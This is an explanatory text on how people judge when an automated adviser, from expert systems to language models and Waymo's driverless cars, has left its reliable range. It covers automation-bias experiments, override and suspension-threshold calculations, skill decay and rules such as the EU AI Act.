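When a monitor flags a change in the inputs, someone has to find out why. The reason determines whether the company should assume covariate shift, label shift or neither, and therefore which error estimate to believe. In the seal example, the estimate was 8 or 13 percent depending on the assumption. The reason may be found in an invoice, a weather report or a conversation with a supplier. A program given the same information could help, but someone would first have to realise that the information mattered.

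People also have to choose what the monitor should detect. The company can judge whether a threshold of 100 is suitable only after deciding how many false alarms it can investigate and how long it can tolerate a higher error rate. People must still check whether the system fits its problem, because every chart measures success against the old problem definition.

Other questions can't be answered yet by either a person or a program. Suppose the supplier in world B changed its materials without telling anyone. The readings and invoices would be the same, so the stores manager would have no more information than the monitor, and the proof would apply to both. Nobody at the company could tell that the adviser's error had risen from 6 to 24 percent until fitters opened some pumps.

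At 20 findings a week, that would take a little over a week, since about 22 findings are enough to detect a rise that large. The company could shorten the wait by having fitters inspect a random sample of faulty pumps early. The sample needs to be random because the pumps fitters reach first may be the ones whose faults are easiest to diagnose. A bank that uses a model to refuse loans has a harder problem, because it doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. To learn how often those refusals were wrong, it has to lend to a few of these people anyway.

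## How well people judge whether a system can be relied on

Until enough labels arrive, the water company depends on people to notice when the pump adviser is operating outside its envelope. The argument for a human judge assumes that people can notice this because they know facts the program lacks. But a dispatcher may know that the reservoirs are low and still load the van with whatever part the program recommends. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested how people use their wider knowledge once a program has given them an answer. One of the most detailed early experiments tested airline pilots.

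### Thirty pilots and a poor route

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how pilots change a route in flight, for example when a storm moves into their path. The 30 pilots came from eight airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about an hour and a half learning a planning program, then worked through the same four cases while thinking aloud. The program displayed the current weather and a forecast for an hour ahead, and it calculated the time and fuel for any route.

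The researchers assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions. In the sketching version, a pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the program filled in the altitudes, fuel and arrival time. In the request version, a pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case, with the limits set to no turbulence and no rain.

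Case 3 was set up so that the program could suggest a poor route. The flight was from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, with scattered thunderstorms along the way. Some reached 43,000 feet, while the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The program treated the forecast as certain. Under the strictest limits on turbulence and rain, it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms, which could well have grown and merged because summer storms in Texas are known to be volatile. A western route was better, and the program would suggest one if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain.

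The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten, who chose the program's initial suggestion or a route much like it.

| Case | Program's suggestion | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North, close to a storm: reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | North, with a tailwind: the most efficient | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | East, between two storms: poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | North: slightly faster, but the storm was drifting that way | 5 | 5 | 7 |

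The Case 3 figures suggest that seeing the program's route made pilots more likely to accept a bad one, but groups of ten are too small to establish this. Between them, the sketching and automatic groups had five pilots who chose the eastern route. If the version made no difference, the chance that at most one of those five would be in the sketching group is

[C(10,0) × C(10,5) + C(10,1) × C(10,4)] / C(20,5) = 2,352 / 15,504 = 0.15

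where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pilots from *n*. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, in its one-sided form. Combining the two groups that could get suggestions, which makes it seven pilots in 20 against one in ten, also gives 0.15. If the true rates were 10 and 40 percent, an experiment would need about 30 pilots in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A longer account for NASA, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. That is a lot to rest on one pilot against four.

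Case 1 gives much firmer evidence that suggestions influence pilots. In both groups that could get a route from the program, nine in ten pilots took the one it suggested, compared with two in ten of those who sketched their own. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 250 experiments. Six of the pilots who sketched flew further north in case the storm moved. Both routes were reasonable, though, so following the program did not harm any pilot.

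In Case 2 the suggestions helped. A line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago. The storm looked smaller at its southern end, but a southern route met headwinds. Four sketchers went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Only one of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions did the same. In Case 3, one sketcher drew a route around the whole storm that used 24 percent more fuel than the western one. Taking the suggestions away would protect pilots from the occasional bad one, but some pilots would then choose less efficient routes.

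Case 4 had no right or wrong answer. The northern route saved three minutes and about 2 percent of the fuel, but pilots commonly try to pass upwind of a thunderstorm, which here meant going south because the storm was moving slowly north-east. Ten of the 30 chose the southern route. They had the same facts as the others but valued safety margin differently, so the disagreement was about what counts as a good result, which is part of the problem definition.

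### Why the pilots weren't simply trusting the program

Layton and colleagues found labels such as "overreliance" too shallow because they name the result without explaining how a pilot arrived at it. The same objection seems to apply to attributing Case 3 to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or without looking for any.

The pilots don't seem to have accepted the suggestions blindly either. In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the request group. The automatic-suggestion group therefore explored alternatives the most, even though it also had the most pilots who chose the bad route.

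One pilot's transcript shows how this could happen. He first compared the suggested eastern route with the original plan, before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route, rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third, and accepted the eastern one. In the debriefing, he said he would actually prefer the western route. Several others in his group likewise rejected the alternative on a single criterion and accepted the suggestion without asking what would happen if the forecast near it was wrong.

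The only sketcher who chose the eastern route did so without any suggestion. Even though he planned the route himself, he never compared it as a whole with a western one. He picked one leg at a time from a close-up map, always turning away from the nearest storm. Afterwards, he too said that the western route was clearly better.

Layton and colleagues found no apparent relation between how well pilots did and the number or kind of hours they had flown.

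In these transcripts, some pilots never looked at the evidence that mattered, while others looked at plenty of evidence but reasoned from the program's starting point. A person can also look carefully and independently but not know enough to tell a good answer from a bad one. A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another.

### Not looking

In Case 1, all the pilots had access to the same weather data, but the sketching version led its users to look at a particular part of it. Partway round the storm, a sketcher had to choose between turning towards the destination and continuing east for another leg. To choose, he had to bring up a map that showed the shorter leg passing close to the forecast storm. Sketchers then began to wonder whether the forecast might be wrong. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go." Most of the pilots who could get suggestions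 saw a finished route on a map of the whole country, thought it looked fine and didn't investigate further.

One method tested for getting people to look more closely was to make them build the answer themselves. In Case 1, six of the ten pilots who sketched routes themselves worked out more than one in detail, compared with two of the 20 other pilots. The designers had expected automatic suggestions to make users think less about uncertain forecasts, but didn't realise this would affect Case 1 until they saw the results. They concluded that designers need to predict what users will do in specific situations and then test those predictions.

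The water company could use the same idea by having the dispatcher enter the reservoir level before the adviser displays a part. This would take seconds and draw her attention to the missing fact. But it only helps with facts somebody has thought to include. The sketching version didn't require anyone to open the wind display, and in Case 2 three of the ten sketchers never did, so they didn't know about the headwinds.

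Adding more displays is not a safe solution to this problem. Some pilots in Case 3 planned the first part of the flight with the forecast map open, apparently without noticing that it didn't show the current weather. Layton and colleagues suggest an alert that warns when a route passes too close to a developing storm, but they didn't test one. An alert also has to be right often enough for people to keep reading it, which was a problem for the nurses who got too many sepsis alerts.

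### Reasoning from the program's answer

*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997), by the same group, reports on the 30 pilots together with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. The dispatchers took part in an identical experiment, which *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes separately. The group concluded that a suggestion that arrives early in a person's thinking can change how they assess the situation, as well as how they compare the options.

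The effect on assessing the situation is more worrying, because someone checking reliability has to ask whether the program's model of the world is still right. If the suggestion has already led her to adopt that model, she may check the answer carefully and find that it follows from the model. For example, a dispatcher who reads "blocked intake" before going over the five readings will find that all of them agree with it.

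One possible remedy is for people to work on the problem before they see the program's answer. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested this in *Weasel* with 18 members of the American armed forces. Their program, also called Weasel, lists the ways an enemy might arrange its forces, given the user's assumptions about the enemy's position, units and habits. It is meant to catch possibilities that planners overlook. In one of the three scenarios, however, Weasel's list left out every arrangement in which the enemy defended all the approaches.

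The planners used three procedures, one for each scenario, in varying order. In one, they wrote their own list, then chose between it and Weasel's. In another, they wrote their own list and could revise it after seeing Weasel's. In the third, they saw Weasel's list before writing anything. Two evaluators with army experience scored every list from 1 to 10.

Weasel improved the lists across all the scenarios. Nearly all of the improvement came from the 13 less experienced planners, whose scores rose close to those of the five experts. On the scenario with the incomplete list, average scores were no worse with Weasel than without it, but some planners repeated the list's omission. The paper reports three such planners in one sentence and five in the next, compared with one who made the same mistake without Weasel.

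Writing a list first didn't seem to protect these five people, since four of them had done so. Two of the three procedures began with a list, so we would expect three or four of the five to have started that way if the order made no difference. The numbers are tiny, but they don't support listing first as a remedy. Knowing the field well was no obvious defence either, since three of the five were experts, though only five experts took part.

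Hayes and colleagues suspect that a single risky plan, like the eastern route, is more dangerous than an incomplete list. But in one respect the incomplete list is harder to notice, because a pilot can see that a route runs between two storms, while a planner reading Weasel's list sees only sensible arrangements and has to think of the missing one.

### A program that criticises

Another remedy is to reverse the roles, so that the person produces the answer and the program comments on it. Researchers at Ohio State University tried this in blood banks. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist has to identify any antibodies in the patient's blood that could attack the donated cells. Technologists rule possibilities in or out from a panel of test results, which takes many small steps and makes errors easy.

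*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports a pilot study from the 1990s, though the journal put the paper online much later. The study compared two versions of the same kind of program with 32 certified technologists. The first version completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. The second monitored the technologist's own analysis and pointed out apparent mistakes. Technologists made 29 percent more errors with the first version than with the second.

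That comparison doesn't show whether technologists would do better with no program at all. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested this in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* by comparing technologists who had a critic with technologists who worked unaided. Across four test cases, those with the critic reached the wrong diagnosis significantly less often, and such a difference would arise by chance less than once in 200,000 times.

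A critic also has a reliability envelope. It can flag only the mistakes its developers foresaw, so on an unfamiliar case it may flag nothing, or may flag a step that is right. But by then the technologist has done the analysis and formed a view. If the critic flags nothing, she is roughly as well off as she would have been without it, provided she doesn't take that as approval. When a program that supplies answers is wrong, she sees the wrong answer before she has formed her own view.

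The water company could have the pump adviser check the dispatcher's diagnosis instead of giving its own first. The dispatcher would enter the likely fault, and the adviser would flag a disagreement only if the readings indicated a different one. In the drought she might enter "air in the pipe", and the adviser, which has no term for that, would report that the readings indicate a blocked intake. She would then have to overrule it, but she would already have her own diagnosis to use instead. This arrangement takes more of her time and works only if she can diagnose pumps, and the company may have bought the adviser because she can't.

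### People as filters

David Woods, an engineer at Westinghouse, described this difficulty in the mid-1980s. In *Cognitive Technologies*, he imagines a typical "computer consultant" of the period. The machine selects which facts to request, the user types them in, the machine offers a solution, and the user accepts or rejects it. The designers have worked to make the solutions usually correct. They have left the user to gather data and filter out bad solutions because the machine can't do either.

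Woods thought filtering a machine's suggestions was a poor job to give anyone. The user is responsible for the outcome and has the authority, in principle, to override the machine. In practice, she may find grounds to reject whatever it suggests, or she may never override it because the consequences of going against its advice and being wrong would be too serious for her. Woods called this a double bind. When a doctor refers a patient to a human specialist, by contrast, responsibility generally passes to the specialist along with the decision.

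He also asked how good people were at telling correct machine solutions from incorrect ones, and reported that researchers knew very little about it. He suggested measuring it with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from the amount of evidence she wants before she overrides. The theory shows why filtering can do harm. Let *e* be the share of the program's answers that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong answers that the user overrides, and *f* the share of right answers that she overrides by mistake. If she always finds the right answer when she overrides a wrong one, then

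error after filtering = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the dispatcher overrides 60 percent of the adviser's wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. In a drought, when the adviser is wrong 30 percent of the time, her overrides cut the error rate to 19 percent (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1). In an ordinary winter, when it is wrong 6 percent of the time, they nearly double the error rate to 11.8 percent (0.06 × 0.4 + 0.94 × 0.1), which is over the company's limit. This happens because the adviser is right so often in winter that she overrides more right answers than wrong ones.

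Her overrides help only if *e* is greater than *f*/(*f* + *h*), which here is 14 percent. In winter she should demand much stronger evidence before overriding. If she overrode only 1 percent of right answers, then under the usual bell-curve assumptions she would catch about 21 percent of wrong ones, and the error would be 5.7 percent, a little better than the adviser alone. How readily she should overrule the adviser therefore depends on whether it is inside its envelope. She can't tell that from individual answers, but she could from a reservoir gauge.

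Woods wanted designers to treat the person and the machine as one "joint cognitive system" and to judge it by whether the two do better together than either could alone. He drew on studies by James Alty and Michael Coombs of people seeking help at university computer centres. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser controlled the conversation, asked for particular facts and announced a solution. This usually solved a problem, but often only one similar to the user's. In the better meetings, both people helped to work out what the problem was. So a machine that only gives solutions may also weaken the problem check, because nobody in the exchange asks what the user is trying to do. Woods preferred machines that point out side effects, unmet conditions and facts the user may have forgotten, and he mentioned critics as one way to build them.

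### Language models as advisers

All of these experiments used expert systems or search programs that covered a narrow field. A language model gives fluent advice on almost anything, so its user has fewer cues that a question is outside the range where the model is reliable.

The best-known early test was an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues published in 2023 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The researchers designed one business task so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would get it wrong. The figures in a spreadsheet pointed to the wrong conclusion, and interview notes showed why it was wrong. About 84 percent of consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer. The share was about 19 percentage points lower among those who used GPT-4, and a short training session in using it did not help.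 The GPT-4 users' written recommendations were still rated higher in quality than those of consultants without AI, whether or not the conclusion was right.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would probably avoid a trap like that one. But people using current models can still be in the same position as the consultants, who had the facts the model had failed to use in their interview notes. Many of them still accepted its answer.

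In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) had people judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People generally overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then reworded the explanations to sound as sure as the model's internal probabilities warranted. With these, people's confidence matched the answers' actual accuracy more closely, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

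Wording explanations to match the model's confidence is a tested remedy for people who lack the knowledge to judge an answer themselves, because it gives them some of the model's information. But it can't give them information the model lacks. In the drought, the adviser's confidence in "blocked intake" would be as high as ever, so an explanation that matched it would sound confident too.

### When nobody knows how good the adviser is

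A person who knew exactly how often a model was right on each kind of question could work out how much weight to give its advice. Nobody knows this for conditions in which the model hasn't been measured. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a rational person without this knowledge can still be sure of gaining from the advice.

In their main case, the person is estimating a number, such as the effect of an experiment that nobody has run yet. She has her own estimate, *H*, and the model supplies another. She can combine them as

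combined estimate = *H* + *b* × *r*

Here *r* is the part of the model's estimate that she couldn't have predicted from her own, and *b* is the weight she gives it. If she knew how *r* relates to the truth, she could benefit from almost any new information in it. If she doesn't know, she needs a weight that is sure to help under every possibility she takes seriously. Byun and Wilder prove that a safe positive weight exists exactly when

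*γ* < *δ* × Var(*H* | *θ*) / Var(*H*)

where *θ* is the truth. The symbol *δ* stands for the weakest link, measured as a covariance, that she thinks there could be between the model's estimates and the truth. The symbol *γ* stands for the strongest link that there could be between the model's errors and hers. The fraction is the share of the variation in her estimates that is noise. In their model it equals 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between her estimates and the truth.

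If the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, *γ* is zero or negative, and the condition holds for any model that has some link with the truth. If the errors tend to go the same way, the condition is harder to meet, and it is hardest for people who are good at the task. For example, if *δ* is 0.4, *γ* can be as high as 0.3 for a weak forecaster with a *ρ* of 0.5, but it has to be below 0.076 for a strong one with a *ρ* of 0.9. Byun and Wilder remark that when errors overlap, using the AI mainly reflects the human's weakness and is closer to automation than to teamwork.

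They then compared the errors of people and language models on collections of real forecasting and social science questions. The errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap noticeably but didn't reliably remove it.

A human judge adds protection only if she makes mistakes on different occasions from the programs, and on these forecasting questions people and models tended to be wrong together. But the people had no special source of information, unlike a fitter standing beside a half-empty reservoir. The result is a reason to choose judges who have information the system lacks, and to be wary of relying on someone who has only the same information.

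The table lists the remedies by the failure they address. The experiments measured different things, so their effects can't be ranked.

| Why the check fails | Remedy | Measured effect | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person doesn't look | Have her build the answer step by step | 6 of 10 pilots compared several routes in detail, against 2 of 20 with suggestions | Misses facts that no step requires, such as the wind |
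| The person reasons from the program's answer | Have her answer before she sees the program's answer | No sign of a benefit among 18 military planners | Too few people to rule out a modest one |
| The person reasons from the program's answer | Have the program criticise her work | About 22 percent fewer errors than when the program completed parts of the task | Needs a user who can do the task |
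| The person lacks the knowledge to tell | Word explanations to match the model's confidence | People distinguished right from wrong answers better | Fails when the model is confidently wrong |
| The person and the model make the same errors | Tell the model to look for what others missed | Less overlap between their errors | Some overlap usually remains |

### Losing the skill to judge

Several of these remedies need a user who knows the work, but using the system may weaken that knowledge. Woods argued that people learn to diagnose faults by diagnosing them, just as they learn manual skills by practice, so he asked how the user of a machine expert would develop or keep the expertise needed to filter its output. He quoted a complaint about programs that lay out a whole circuit except for the last five wires, which the engineer is supposed to finish. She doesn't know why the program put anything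 where it did, so she has to think the whole problem through from the beginning.

Some developers had a commercial reason to make this worse. Woods had heard them worry that good explanations from a diagnostic program would make users skilled enough to leave and compete with the company.

Evidence from practice has begun to appear in medicine. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported on four Polish centres where experienced doctors had started to use AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at examinations that doctors carried out without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The researchers didn't assign doctors to use the AI at random, so a difference in patients or workload between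 the two periods may account for part of the drop.

If the effect is real, it is a problem for any plan that has people take over when a system is outside the conditions in which it is reliable. The water company plans to have fitters diagnose pumps themselves if there is a drought. After nine winters with the adviser, they may be much worse at diagnosis than the two veterans whose rules went into the first version, and new fitters may never have learned it.

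The company could give its dispatchers regular practice by withholding the adviser's answer on one fault in ten, which at 20 faults a week gives two a week to share among the staff. It could also estimate *h* and *f* by testing dispatchers on a mix of old cases in which the adviser was right and others in which it was wrong. If a dispatcher caught 60 percent of 30 wrong answers, her true rate could still be anywhere from about 42 to 78 percent, and narrowing that to ten points either way would take around 90 wrong answers. Even then, she would probably do better on the test than at work, because people who know they are being tested look harder than they do late on a busy day.

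## Who decides, and what happens when a check fails

A dispatcher who has kept her skills may recognise the drought on its first day, but the vans will keep carrying the wrong parts until someone with the authority to do so suspends the pump adviser.

### From a doubt to a restart

A sound judgement about an AI system protects people only if someone raises the doubt and a person with authority hears it and restricts or suspends the system. A fallback procedure then has to handle its cases, and the system should return only under conditions stated in advance.

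Delay at any of these steps lets the errors continue. In the drought, the adviser's error rate rises from 6 to 30 percent, which at 20 faults a week means almost five extra wrong parts a week. Suppose the dispatcher notices on the second day but waits for the Friday meeting to mention it. Her supervisor wants the head of maintenance, who is on holiday, to decide. If the decision takes three weeks, the company sends out about 14 extra wrong parts.

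Gaube and colleagues write that an overseer needs enough understanding to see when to act and enough control to do so. They warn that oversight without that control creates an illusion, because people are responsible for preventing harm they have no means to prevent. The Michigan committee that paused the sepsis alerts had that control.

The water company could let the duty engineer suspend the adviser without anyone else's approval but require the head of maintenance to approve restarting it. Restarting it too early brings the errors back, which is worse than wasting some of the fitters' time with a needless suspension.

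When a check fails, restricting where the system operates is often enough. In April 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had no final fix for cars that might drive onto flooded roads, and its engineers were still working on the software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes how the company narrowed the cars' approved operating conditions, in effect their operational design domain, to exclude more situations where a car was likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road.

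### How sure the judge has to be

Let *p* be the probability that a system is outside its envelope. Let *c* be the extra cost per case of using the fallback when the system is in fact sound, and *L* the extra loss per case of continuing when it is not. Suspending has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, and continuing has an expected cost of *pL*. Suspending is therefore better when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

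If *c* is 1 and *L* is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 percent. A judge who is 95 percent sure that the system is sound should still suspend it, because the remaining 5 percent chance that it is unsound is above the threshold.

For the pump adviser, suppose a fitter's diagnosis before the van sets out costs £40, and a wrong part costs £3,500, mostly for a second visit and tankers of water. Fitters working alone are wrong on 6 percent of faults in any weather, and the adviser has the same error rate in an ordinary winter, so *c* is £40. In a drought the adviser is wrong 24 percentage points more often than the fitters, which costs £840 per fault. Continuing to use the adviser saves the £40 diagnosis, so *L* is £800. The threshold is again 4.8 percent.

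A single alarm can be enough to cross it. In the earlier monitor example, about 15 percent of alarms were real. Suppose the company suspends the adviser for a week after every alarm. Over 1,000 weeks, suspensions for the 50 false alarms would cost 50 × 20 × £40 = £40,000, and suspensions for the 9 real ones would save 9 × 20 × £800 = £144,000.

The result depends heavily on the fallback. Let *a* be the price of the fitter's visit and *w* the cost of a wrong part. Let *e*₁ be the adviser's error rate inside its envelope, *e*₂ its error rate outside, and *e*₃ the fitters' error rate. Then

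*c* = *a* + (*e*₃ − *e*₁)*w*

*L* = (*e*₂ − *e*₃)*w* − *a*

These add up to (*e*₂ − *e*₁)*w*, which doesn't depend on the fallback. If the fitters get worse, *c* rises by as much as *L* falls, and the threshold rises linearly.

| Fitters' error rate | *c* | *L* | Suspend when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | £40 | £800 | 4.8 percent |
| 12 percent | £250 | £590 | 30 percent |
| 18 percent | £460 | £380 | 55 percent |
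| 29 percent | £845 | −£5 | Never |

If years of relying on the adviser have doubled the fitters' error rate to 12 percent, one alarm is no longer enough reason to switch it off, and the company should look for more evidence. At 29 percent, the company would do better to keep using the adviser even if it knew there was a drought. A company that lets its manual skills decay can therefore end up with no good reason to switch the system off, even when it performs badly.

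The threshold also depends on whose losses the judge counts. Suppose the company pays only £1,000 of the £3,500 and its customers bear the rest, in days without water. With skilled fitters, *c* is still £40, but *c* + *L* drops to £240 and the threshold rises to 17 percent. The company would then carry on after an alarm that has a 15 percent chance of being real, even though suspension would be better counting the customers' losses too. This is one argument for giving someone outside the company the power to suspend.

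In practice, *p* and the costs will be rough estimates. The rule is still useful because the threshold is often so low that rough estimates are enough to decide.

### When everything needs help at once

The rule also treats each case separately, which works only if the fallback can handle any number of cases at once. But one event can push many systems outside their envelopes at the same time, leaving fewer human checkers for each case.

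On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm before it proceeds. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in requests that led to a backlog, and slow replies added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmations early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The company eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

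SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports in its account of a March 2026 public hearing that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes during the outage. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. The surge also slowed the Waymo hotline that emergency crews could use to report a car in their way.

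Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. An invented example shows how such a failure can happen. Suppose a company runs 1,500 cars, each of which needs help 1 percent of the time. If they need it independently, about 15 need it at once on average, and 30 remote workers will nearly always be enough. If a power cut makes 40 percent of the cars need help together, those 30 workers have 600 cars to help. The company could not have seen this risk in months of quick replies, because no single cause had made so many cars need help at once.

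The cars' own fallback, stopping to wait for advice, also worked badly when many cars did it at once. One stopped car causes little trouble, but hundreds can jam a city. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is hard if remote workers handle each car separately.

Waymo's remedy is to send cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the load on remote workers, but it also removes a human check. Waymo didn't report in its account how often remote workers had corrected a car's choice. If they almost never did, removing the check loses little. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*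 (2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance.

California has since given emergency officials some direct authority. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that officials can send a company an electronic request for its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. This removes several steps between doubting the cars and restricting them, but cars already stuck in a jam still can't leave.

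The water company's fallback could fail in the same way. Suppose it has four fitters who can each diagnose ten pumps a week. In an ordinary week they could cover all 20 faults. In a severe drought there may be 60 faults a week, so the queue grows by 20 a week, and after four weeks 80 pumps are waiting. The cost of relying on fitters then includes the delay, so *c* is much higher than £40. It may be best to send fitters to hospitals and other urgent sites and keep using the adviser elsewhere. An agreement to borrow fitters from a company in another region would help more, provided the two regions don't usually have droughts at the same time.

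### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 show the whole sequence, including a restart that didn't last. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists the first events. On April 11 and 19, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company improved how its cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

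The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the causes. A separate Safety Board considered the matter on June 1, asked for more information and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo could therefore restrict driving within a day and spend three weeks on the harder question of what was wrong. It began updating the software on June 16 and began returning cars to freeways on June 25. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported on July 30 that freeway service in the Bay Area would resume within days.

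The incidents started again in the autumn. In its next recall filing, Waymo reported eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In one of the early November incidents, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In another, a car drove briefly onto the shoulder to get around police who were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

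This time the state acted first, when the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The DMV also noted that the cars had done this after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

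The company's committee hadn't stopped the service in October, and the reason isn't public. One possible reason is that eight cars over five weeks can look like a run of bad luck, while seven in a single night look like a pattern. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter quotes Waymo as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents", whereas the DMV called them recurrent. Waymo also cites 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure is an average over all its driverless miles. Closed freeway lanes make up so few of those miles that the average could stay excellent even if the cars handled every closure badly.

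The DMV's order applied only in California, but Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. This was a strong fallback because passengers still had a ride, though a slower one, on roads where the cars had a long record. That made *c* small, while *L* included the chance of hitting a road worker, so even a slight doubt justified the restriction.

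### Conditions for coming back

In June, Waymo returned to the freeways after a software update. The update alone doesn't show that the cars now behave differently. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are asking whether an earlier update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

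According to Potter, the DMV has set no date and requires proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Such proof can take a lot of data. If the chance of wrongly entering a closure is *q*, the chance of passing *n* closures without a mistake is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an entry to be 95 percent confident that *q* is below one in 1,000. Waymo could stage some of them, but staged closures may lack whatever confused the cars on Route 101.

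A condition for return is much easier to set when people know why a system left its envelope. The water company can bring the adviser back once the reservoirs have refilled, with a few checks on its first answers. If the error rate had jumped for no known reason, the company would have to run the adviser without showing the dispatcher its answers, and compare them with the fitters' findings. It would need about 300 findings, which would take 15 weeks to collect, to show with the usual error margins that the rate was back at 6 percent and not still at 10. Someone will probably press for an earlier restart, so the company should write the condition down beforehand.

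### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on both the maker and the user of a high-risk system, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, lending, policing and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to detect anomalies, disregard an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". If the organisation has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the maker and the authorities and "suspend the use of that system".

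That is a clear duty to act on a breached envelope, provided the breach creates a risk of that kind. The Act covers a changed problem less fully. It requires organisations to follow the instructions, which state the intended purpose, and anyone who starts using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose takes on the maker's duties. But neither article requires anyone to ask whether the original purpose is still worth serving. The pump adviser would probably not count as high-risk, because it only chooses parts and isn't a safety component of the water supply.

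Neither article applies yet. They were due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amending regulation took effect on July 27 and moved the date for stand-alone systems to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new date as August 2, 2028.

American guidance on banks' models used to describe both checks unusually well. The 2011 version, SR 11-7, said monitoring should establish whether "changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, or market conditions" meant that a bank had to adjust or replace a model. It also told banks to verify that "any extension of the model beyond its original scope is valid". The first instruction covers a breached envelope and some changes in the problem, and the second covers a new use.

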